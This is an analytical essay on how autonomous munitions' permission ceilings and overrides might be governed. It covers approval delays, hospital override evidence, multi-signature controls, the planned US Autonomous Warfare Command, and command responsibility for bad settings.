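Robotics researchers stress that a reduced mode needs its own explicit limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also warns that stopping at once can be dangerous, such as when a robot is supporting a person. An armed munition poses the same problem, because it may have no harmless place to stop. The paper adds that normal work should resume only after someone has fixed the fault and renewed the robot's authority.

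Slow recovery suits a munition hunting vehicles near a town, but it would suit a gun defending a base against rockets very badly. If a rocket arrives every three seconds, three can land in the time it takes to record ten clean seconds. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive system under mass attack needs a different recovery rule and would standardise only the process for setting that rule.

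### Urgent requests and automatic return

Often the link works and nobody is shooting at the unit, but the target will soon be gone. Suppose a company sees a rocket launcher pull into an orchard, and the brigade has not allowed rocket launchers as a target class. The company's terminal shows which headquarters set the limit and fills in a request with the class, a box around the orchard, a period of 20 minutes and a picture. An officer at brigade checks the picture and the casualty estimate and approves. The brigade's terminal then sends the munition a signed message that permits the class inside the box. The permission expires automatically after 20 minutes.

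If the theatre commander tightens a limit during those 20 minutes, the software should apply the tighter limit at once. When the unlock runs out, the company should return to the ceiling then in force, which may not be the one it started with. The software should also refuse to begin an attack that it cannot finish before the unlock runs out. Otherwise the unlock may end while a munition is diving on the launcher, and breaking off in the last two seconds may send the warhead into the orchard's farmhouse.

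A munition waiting for permission also needs a default. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that the system should hold for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if it receives no authority. Otherwise, an action that finishes before a human can intervene in practice happens without authority. He proposes that a mechanism outside the AI model enforce this, so that an enemy who misleads the model cannot also get around its limits.

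The wait for an answer depends on how busy the approver is. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and decisions vary in length around an average. If an approver can handle μ requests an hour and receives λ, the average time from request to answer is

W = 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

An approver who can handle five requests an hour and receives four has spare capacity, but requests bunch together, so each takes an hour on average. If only two arrive an hour, the average falls to 20 minutes. With either average, a target visible for eight minutes is gone before the approver answers.

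| Requests the approver can handle per hour | Requests arriving per hour | Average wait for an answer | Share answered within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 60 minutes | 12% |
| 5 | 2 | 20 minutes | 33% |
| 5 | Almost none | 12 minutes | 49% |
| 20 | 4 | Just under 4 minutes | 88% |

Even with no queue, an approver who needs 12 minutes per decision will miss about half of these targets. At four requests an hour, adding a second approver cuts the average wait from 60 minutes to about 14, but no amount of staff can cut it below the 12 minutes the decision takes. Shortening the decision to three minutes helps far more, as the last row shows. Prepared forms and automatic casualty estimates would help approvers decide that quickly, though they may also decide carelessly.

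Letting urgent requests jump the queue works only while they are rare. If one of the four hourly requests is urgent and the approver drops everything for it, the answer takes 15 minutes on average. Once units learn this and mark all four as urgent, the average returns to an hour.

A request that needs two headquarters is slower still. If a battalion wants 25 minutes, the brigade allows 15 and the task force allows 20, both must raise their ceilings. If the average wait is an hour at brigade and 20 minutes at the task force, asking one after the other takes an average of 80 minutes. The software could send both requests at once, which would cut the average to about 65 minutes. For an eight-minute target, the unit must either have permission before the target appears or use an override.

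### What hospitals have learned about overrides

Armed forces have long built overrides into equipment. Some military systems have a "battle short", a switch that bypasses safety interlocks so that equipment such as a radar keeps running in combat even if it may overheat. Forces do not seem to publish how often crews use these switches. A battle short is also an imperfect comparison for a targeting override, because a crew that misuses a battle short mostly endangers itself and its own equipment, while a misused targeting override usually endangers other people.

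Hospitals have published much better data. Many electronic record systems let staff "break the glass", which means giving a reason to open a record they normally have no right to see. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, reports a study by Røstad of eight hospitals in central Norway. Their system had a general exception for legitimate needs the normal rules missed, and a separate route for emergencies. In one month, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, for 17 per cent of all record views, and the emergency route 67 times.

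At another hospital, Rikshospitalet in Oslo, staff used the general exception for about 15 per cent of the documents they opened. A third of its most frequent users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Of 17 frequent users interviewed, about half called it irritating and the rest said one gets used to it. An earlier analysis of hospital logs, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), had already concluded that such uses were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

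A warning puts some people off. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, studied a large hospital in Porto, where Portuguese law lets only a defined group of staff see genetic test reports. Before May 2009 nothing stopped other staff from opening the reports, and they opened 842 in 18 months. The hospital then added a pop-up that explained the law and the possible consequences and required a reason. By the end of 2012, staff outside the group had made 5,608 attempts and had given up on 45 per cent of them.

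Attempts per month rose from about 47 to 127, but the number of stored reports also nearly tripled, so the number of attempts per report barely changed. The warning seems to have deterred some staff when they saw it, but not to have changed their habits. The logs don't make clear whether those who gave up were merely curious or were doctors who needed the report.

The reasons users gave were not very informative. They chose "urgency" for 40 per cent of the accesses, and one user chose it 134 times out of 137. Another user claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times. Among the people who wrote their own reason, about half said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. The access list probably should have included those doctors, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the hospital review who belongs on it.

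Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, have some limits that staff can override and others that they can't. A nurse can dismiss the warning at a "soft" limit, but at a "hard" limit has to reprogram the pump or stop using its safety software. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Infusions that used the safety software produced an average of 33 alerts per 100 infusions. Staff overrode about 93 per cent of soft-limit alerts and 98 per cent of warnings about large changes in rate.

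Hard limits produced only 2.5 alerts per 100 infusions but accounted for 68 per cent of the events that Souza and colleagues count as corrections. That figure overstates the benefit of hard limits, because they counted every hard-limit alert as a correction, whether or not the dose would have hurt anyone. The researchers, who all work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, acknowledge that the data cannot show how many serious errors the alerts prevented. A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness either, since many of the alerts concerned dose changes that doctors expected.

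Evidence from newborn care better shows what a hard limit is for. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts. Nurses overrode 79 per cent of soft warnings about high doses. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some of them at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. These were rare, large mistakes of the kind a tired person makes by misplacing a decimal point.

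In that study, staff still ran the pump without its safety software, and so without the hard limits, for 11 to 16 per cent of infusions, partly because the software's drug list lacked many of the fluids they used. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital where some departments bypassed the list 34 per cent of the time. Some of the list's limits proved too strict, and the hospital revised them. Soldiers who find a munition's locks unworkable may similarly switch to a weapon that has none.

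For a permission table, the pump studies support putting hard locks on the few settings where a wrong value would be disastrous, such as the hospital entries on the no-strike list, and using very few warnings elsewhere. A company commander who has repeatedly dismissed pointless warnings is likely to dismiss an important one too, such as a warning about a school.

### When an exception becomes routine

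The threat of review discourages people from misusing an override, but reviewers can only check so many. The eight Norwegian hospitals recorded about 1,800 exceptions a day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 150 hours of work a day, or about 19 people on eight-hour shifts. Having more reports than anyone can read is a reasonable sign that an exception has become routine, because users will eventually notice that nothing happens when they use it.

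Software can reduce the load by picking out unusual cases. In a trial at Oslo University Hospital that Hystad describes, a program analysed about 7.3 million record views and scored 150 of them as especially suspicious. Managers followed up 29. The method finds unusual behaviour, so it would probably miss an override that every battalion uses in the same way.

Strict review can also deter people from doing what they should. In one Norwegian survey, 5 per cent of respondents had at least once left information unread that they should have read, because the system would log their access. In another, about 15 per cent agreed to some extent that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading such information. Soldiers who expect an investigation after every override may hesitate when they are under attack. This is another reason for a defensive mode that a unit can use without asking anyone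 to excuse it.

The delay calculation helps predict where overrides will be frequent. If a brigade receives four requests an hour for eight-minute targets and answers only one in eight in time, units have a reason to use the override for the other seven. Headquarters can expect dozens of overrides in a day of heavy fighting, even if it describes the override as a last resort.

Frequent overrides of the same ceiling are evidence that something in the table is wrong. If 30 of a month's 40 overrides raise the same timer from 15 minutes to 20 at night, the brigade should consider allowing 20 at night. It should first check what those 30 strikes hit, because units under pressure for results also override often. If the software automatically raised a ceiling whenever enough people had exceeded it, any battalion could loosen its own limits by repeatedly overriding them for a month.

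## Who controls the permission table, and who answers for what it allows?

Anyone who can edit the permission table can obtain any authority in it, whatever their rank. Suppose a sergeant in a task force headquarters manages the user accounts for the fictional munition and can assign roles, but is not allowed to approve strikes. The sergeant could give a spare account the "task force commander" role for five minutes, use it to raise the time limit from 30 minutes to 300, and then remove the role. The software makes no error, because it checks the account's role and the role is genuine.

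Raising a ceiling is the most obvious route, but the ceiling formula also relies on a record of which echelons stand above each unit. For example, a battalion might want 60 minutes when its brigade allows 20.

| What someone can edit | How that person could get the battalion 60 minutes | What a reviewer of the table would see |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings | Raise the entries above the battalion | Changed numbers |
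| Role assignments | Log in as the higher commanders and raise their ceilings | Changed numbers, apparently entered by the right people |
| Role definitions | Let battalion commanders change the brigade's ceiling | A new right |
| The unit hierarchy | Leave the battalion's "higher headquarters" field blank | No change to any ceiling |
| The keys a munition trusts | Make it accept the editor's own signature | Nothing |
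| The munition's code | Remove the comparison with the ceiling | Nothing |

The changes in the later rows are harder to catch. Armies often move battalions between brigades, so a change to the hierarchy looks routine. But if a clerk leaves one field blank for an afternoon, that removes every ceiling set above the battalion. The software should treat the blank as an error and permit nothing until someone fills it in.

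Edward Snowden had this kind of access in 2013 as a systems administrator employed by a contractor at the US National Security Agency. He copied a large store of secret documents that few officials of any rank could have assembled. The agency's director then announced a two-person rule for its systems administrators.

### Four possible owners

The operational commander has the best claim to set ceilings, because the ROE already assign the decision to that person. But a brigade commander who wants 25 minutes should not be able to rewrite the rule that reserves the decision for the task force. Commanders also delegate this kind of work to their staff, so in practice a captain on the night shift may control the table.

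A service software office, such as one responsible for all of an army's munitions, would know which version each munition ran and what error rates testers had measured, but it would be a poor judge of how long a munition should search a particular valley. In the United States, operational orders run from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, while the services recruit, train and equip the forces. A service office that raised a ceiling on its own initiative would be making an operational decision outside that chain of command.

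The contractor wrote the code and may be the only party able to repair it. If the contractor also holds the key that signs updates, it can change any limit or refuse to change one. A private company has already set the boundary of a military operation. In 2022 SpaceX declined a Ukrainian request to switch on its Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later said he had not wanted the company to be complicit in a major act of war.

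Civilian leaders have a legitimacy that the other possible controllers of the permission table lack, at least where voters can remove them. They should decide which rows only they may unlock. But they can't process forty edits a day, and the table does little to restrain the people who control it.

It seems best to divide the work so that none of the four parties can complete a change alone. Suppose the brigade wants to raise its timer from 20 minutes to 35, which requires the task force to raise its ceiling too. The brigade commander proposes the change and the task force commander approves it. The software office can then publish to the munitions only the exact figure that both commanders signed. The contractor delivers code and tests it with practice keys, while the force keeps the live keys. An inspector from outside these organisations can view everything but cannot edit it. Administrative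 access control, which limits whom each administrator may appoint, would stop the software office from creating new commanders.

Someone must still be able to change these rules, because commands merge and people retire. Using another layer of software to control those changes only moves the problem to whoever administers that layer. Final control over changes therefore has to sit outside the software, perhaps in a regulation that names the officials who may alter the division of duties, together with physical keys that several of them must bring to the same room.

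### Requiring several signatures

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes one way to make several officers approve the same act. In its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a component called a legal interlock checks each act against the ROE and returns a verdict such as allow, deny or escalate to a person. For certain classes of engagement, a "conjunction clause" splits the credential the weapon needs to act into shares and places them in interlocks with separate administrators. Each interlock releases its share only after its own allow verdict, and the weapon can act once enough shares are combined. The minimum is two, but the drafter can require every named party. The paper's example pairs a commander with a legal officer.

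In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to make such shares. Suppose the secret is 7, and a computer draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The first officer receives the line's height at step one, 10, and the second and third receive 13 and 16. Any two officers can redraw the line and find where it starts. One officer alone cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If three officers must combine their shares, the system uses a curve instead of a line.

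An act can receive two allow verdicts without two people having looked at the target. An interlock can reach its verdict by applying clauses that the officer approved before the mission, and it refers a case to the officer only if a clause requires it or the clauses don't settle the case. A force that wants two human decisions would have to write that requirement into the clause. It would help that, once a person has approved an escalated act, the interlock carries out only that act.

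AULA applies conjunction clauses to engagements, but they would probably suit edits to the permission table better, because an edit can usually wait an hour and one bad edit can affect every later strike. A small calculation shows the trade-off in choosing how many signatures to require. Suppose each officer can be reached 90 per cent of the time, would approve 5 per cent of bad requests, and judges independently of the others. Each takes 20 minutes on average to answer, with response times that vary as in the earlier queue model.

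| Rule | Enough officers reachable | Bad requests that pass | Average wait if all are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 90% | 5% | 20 minutes |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.25% | 30 minutes |
| Any two of three | 97% | 0.7% | 17 minutes |
| All three | 73% | 0.01% | 37 minutes |

Requiring approval from any two of three people (a commander, a deputy and a lawyer) looks like the best general rule. It is even quicker than asking one officer, because the request doesn't have to wait for the slowest of the three. But the commander and deputy could approve a request without the lawyer. Requiring the lawyer and either of the other two would prevent that, but then no request could be approved while the lawyer was asleep.

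Collusion breaks the assumption that signatories act independently. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that its design still lacks a full threat model, which would have to cover parties who collude while their interlocks report consistent results. In a headquarters, deference is a more likely problem. Separate administrators can protect a legal officer's share from the commander's technicians, but the officer may still defer to the commander, who writes the officer's next performance report. A shared mistake has the same effect as collusion. If a wrong casualty estimate misleads every signatory in 4 of every 100 bad requests, at least 4 per cent of bad requests will pass however many people sign. At least one signatory should therefore come from outside the commander's reporting chain, and preferably work from a different source of information.

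An officer may also approve a request without reading it. The design records the approval under the officer's name but does not prevent it, a limitation acknowledged in the proposal. Fear of being named may make some officers more careful, but it may make little difference after the fortieth request of a shift.

If every signatory must approve a change, the enemy could block all changes by killing one officer or jamming their communications. Named alternates help, but each is another person the enemy could deceive or bribe. Only widening a permission should require several signatures, so that one officer can still narrow it at once.

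An unlawful order remains unlawful however many officers sign it. If all three officers approve a strike meant to punish a village, their shares combine and the munition launches. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves the judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. The signatures in this case produce three defendants where there might have been one, and the International Criminal Court's statute gives no defence to someone who obeyed a manifestly unlawful order. The operator also needs a way to refuse, so a permission in the table should never become a command to fire. The commander should also be unable to replace a reluctant lawyer in the table at short notice, because choosing the signatories is a way of controlling the result.

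AULA is still a design, though simulations of it are under way. Its worked military example is a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and lethal autonomous weapons are reserved for a later paper.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States may soon have a new candidate for control of the permission table. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the military's 12th combatant command. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, says it is meant to address a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology.

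Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a one-page memo of 30 November from Project Agincourt, the team that is setting up the command. The memo sets these dates:

- by 4 December 2026, send implementation guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's proposed purchasing and "service-like" authorities;
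- by 7 January 2027, nominate its first permanent commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability.

The command needs legislation. According to the memo, if Congress does not provide it, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That might get the command started on time, but a later Secretary could withdraw those authorities.

The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Her article does not mention who would set, lock or release the limits in a weapon's software. "Service-like authorities" would usually mean buying equipment and training people, which would make the command a natural choice to manage the table's software. But combatant commands normally direct operations too. If this one did both, a single four-star headquarters could choose the software, keep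 the table and set the ceilings, and any separation of duties would have to be within that headquarters.

Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also create a component command. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that the Army has separately ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. With several headquarters involved, two of them could each keep a permission table for the same munition, so someone would need to decide which table applies.

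Letting units in the field buy their own equipment raises a more immediate problem. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarises an open letter in which the project's leaders promise to give buying decisions and money directly to frontline troops. That should get useful equipment to them sooner, but a battalion that buys its own munitions may also become their first administrator, as the buyer of a home router does, and the seller's factory settings would become the ceilings. The Pentagon could avoid this by requiring sellers to deliver munitions with every reserved setting closed and the theatre headquarters' keys already installed.

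### Who answers for a bad setting?

The law of command responsibility makes superiors answerable for crimes they should have stopped. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power. The International Criminal Court's statute has a similar rule for commanders with effective control over their forces. The United States has joined neither treaty, but the Pentagon's law of war manual accepts the principle.

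A commander's responsibility depends heavily on what he or she could actually have done. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced in commanding troops remotely in a foreign country.

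The doctrine of command responsibility fits software awkwardly because it concerns crimes by subordinates, and a munition cannot commit a crime. If an update makes a munition attack tractors and nobody involved has acted criminally, there is no crime for a superior to answer for. Other forms of responsibility remain. Someone who launched the munition knowing about the fault can be directly liable, someone who was careless can face military discipline, and the state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

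Suppose a battalion commander learns that the latest software update makes a munition mistake tractors for tanks, but has no permission to restore the old version. The commander can still report the fault and decline to use the munition. A commander who launches one over farmland anyway can't use the lack of permission as a defence, because not launching was within the commander's power. An official who received the report and kept the update in service is probably in a worse position, having known about the fault and had the power to fix it. If the software office never shared the test results, the battalion commander may have little to answer for. These are reasons to give commanders a right to stop or withhold the weapon that no permission setting can remove, and to make fault reports record when the recipient opened them.

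A superior who sets a ceiling answers for that choice, but the person who uses the permission remains responsible for the particular strike, just as a driver remains responsible for driving at the speed limit in fog. If a theatre commander allows two-hour searches over open desert and a battalion uses the full two hours beside a market, the battalion bears most of the blame. If the theatre commander set the two-hour limit for the market town itself, much of the blame shifts to the commander.

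The superior's share of responsibility also grows over time. Once strike reports show that a ceiling is leading to civilian deaths, a commander who leaves it unchanged has the kind of information the Protocol describes. A permission table would deliver these reports to headquarters automatically, so headquarters could not easily claim ignorance of them, but this also gives a cautious headquarters a reason to collect fewer.

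A unit may treat "the software permitted it" as approval. The lock only compares a few numbers and does not assess whether the target is worth the risk, and the law still requires whoever decides on an attack to take feasible precautions. AULA's term for a passing verdict, "allow", may encourage the mistake, since a tired operator could easily read it as "approved". "Within limits: decision needed" would be clumsier but more accurate. The software could also prompt the commander to enter a reason for the strike, though units under pressure would soon paste in the same sentence every time.

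Each row of the table could also have a named owner. Australia's defence policy, which *Law at the Speed of AI* uses as a model, requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for every function that uses AI and a record of each transfer of that accountability. In AULA, delegation narrows the authority at each step but leaves the original officer's name at the top. A name would make it easy to find the person to question, but it would not prove fault, because an officer who had recently inherited hundreds of rows might not have read them.

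### Deveraux on accountability

Accountability is the last of four pillars in Deveraux's framework for using autonomous weapons. He expects unintended engagements and does not think an army must dismiss a commander or operator every time. He wants an investigation first, by a team that includes people who can identify technical faults, and he wants it to cover the whole mission from target identification to the final decision. He also wants units to report each use of these weapons and review its effects, and he suggests a mishap database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation.

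For a permission table, the investigation would also have to examine decisions made before the mission. The stages Deveraux lists are all part of the mission, but someone may have set the ceiling months earlier in another country. Investigators would need the version of the table in force at the time, the names of the people who set each entry, and any requests that a headquarters had refused.

The proposed test for what counts as a mishap also leaves a gap. The Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement, which Deveraux quotes, covers force against people or objects that nobody meant to target. It includes collateral damage only if the damage exceeds what the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. Suppose the ROE permit up to 20 expected civilian deaths, and a lawful strike on the intended target kills 18. A database built on this definition would omit the strike because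 it was not an unintended engagement. The database would record many of the munition's errors but miss harm caused by a ceiling that someone had set too high. Reviewers would also need a list of strikes that killed civilians while staying within every limit.

A database for learning and an inquiry for assigning blame can also work against each other, because fewer people will volunteer that they misread the table if the same report could end their careers. US military aviation therefore runs separate safety and legal investigations, and protects what witnesses tell the safety team so that they will speak freely. Deveraux, by contrast, hopes that one reporting effort can both identify who should be accountable and help organisations learn.

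### Does a ceiling take away a subordinate's initiative?

Many Western armed forces profess mission command, in which a senior commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates. The idea grew out of the Prussian and German practice of *Auftragstaktik*. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) warns that technology may end mission command. It argues that when everyone from a squad to a theatre headquarters can see the same picture, a senior commander may start behaving less like a coach and more like a chess player.

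They compare two advances. In 1940 the German 7th Panzer Division made its own decisions in France, and its superiors lacked the technology to control it in detail. In 2003 the whole chain of command could watch the US 1st Marine Division drive into Iraq, so the division's freedom depended on its superiors' restraint. They add that in Afghanistan the theatre commander often had to approve targets for squad and platoon operations. They expect automation to speed up observation and action while moving decisions further up the chain of command.

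Simonetti and Tripodi write about networks and automation, not locks. They offer a few historical cases but don't measure how often senior officers interfere or how much harm this does. Their worry about interference may apply even more strongly to a permission table. A general directing forty companies by radio, at five minutes a call, would need more than three hours. With a permission table, the general could lower all forty companies' ceilings in a minute, without hearing the captains' objections.

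The reply is that mission command has always included limits. *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a leader who provides the intent, sets the risk threshold and defines the outcome, then trusts subordinates to make local decisions. It lists establishing rules and constraints among the functions of mission command. It doesn't discuss software ceilings, but a ceiling resembles these constraints if it leaves real choices below it. A ceiling can also protect those choices. A captain who picks 12 minutes under a published limit of 15 does not have to guess what the colonel would tolerate, and can point to the limit if the colonel complains afterwards.

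That protection is weak if the colonel can change the limit at any moment. It would be stronger if a ceiling normally stayed fixed throughout a mission, and if a general who bypassed the brigade to restrict one company had to give the brigade a reason. Emergencies would need an exception, since a general who knows that a friendly patrol has entered the search area must be able to act at once. The range also has to be wide enough to give the company a real choice, and a floor of 14 minutes with a ceiling of 15 would leave it almost none.

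The objection is harder to answer when it concerns habit. Officers who spend years working inside permitted ranges may come to wait for the software to show what they can do, and a well-designed table could make this worse because it is convenient. Nobody has run such a table for long enough to find out. The log would at least help a force to detect interference from above. If most of a theatre headquarters' changes applied to one company for one afternoon, the headquarters would be running that company rather than setting policy for whole areas.
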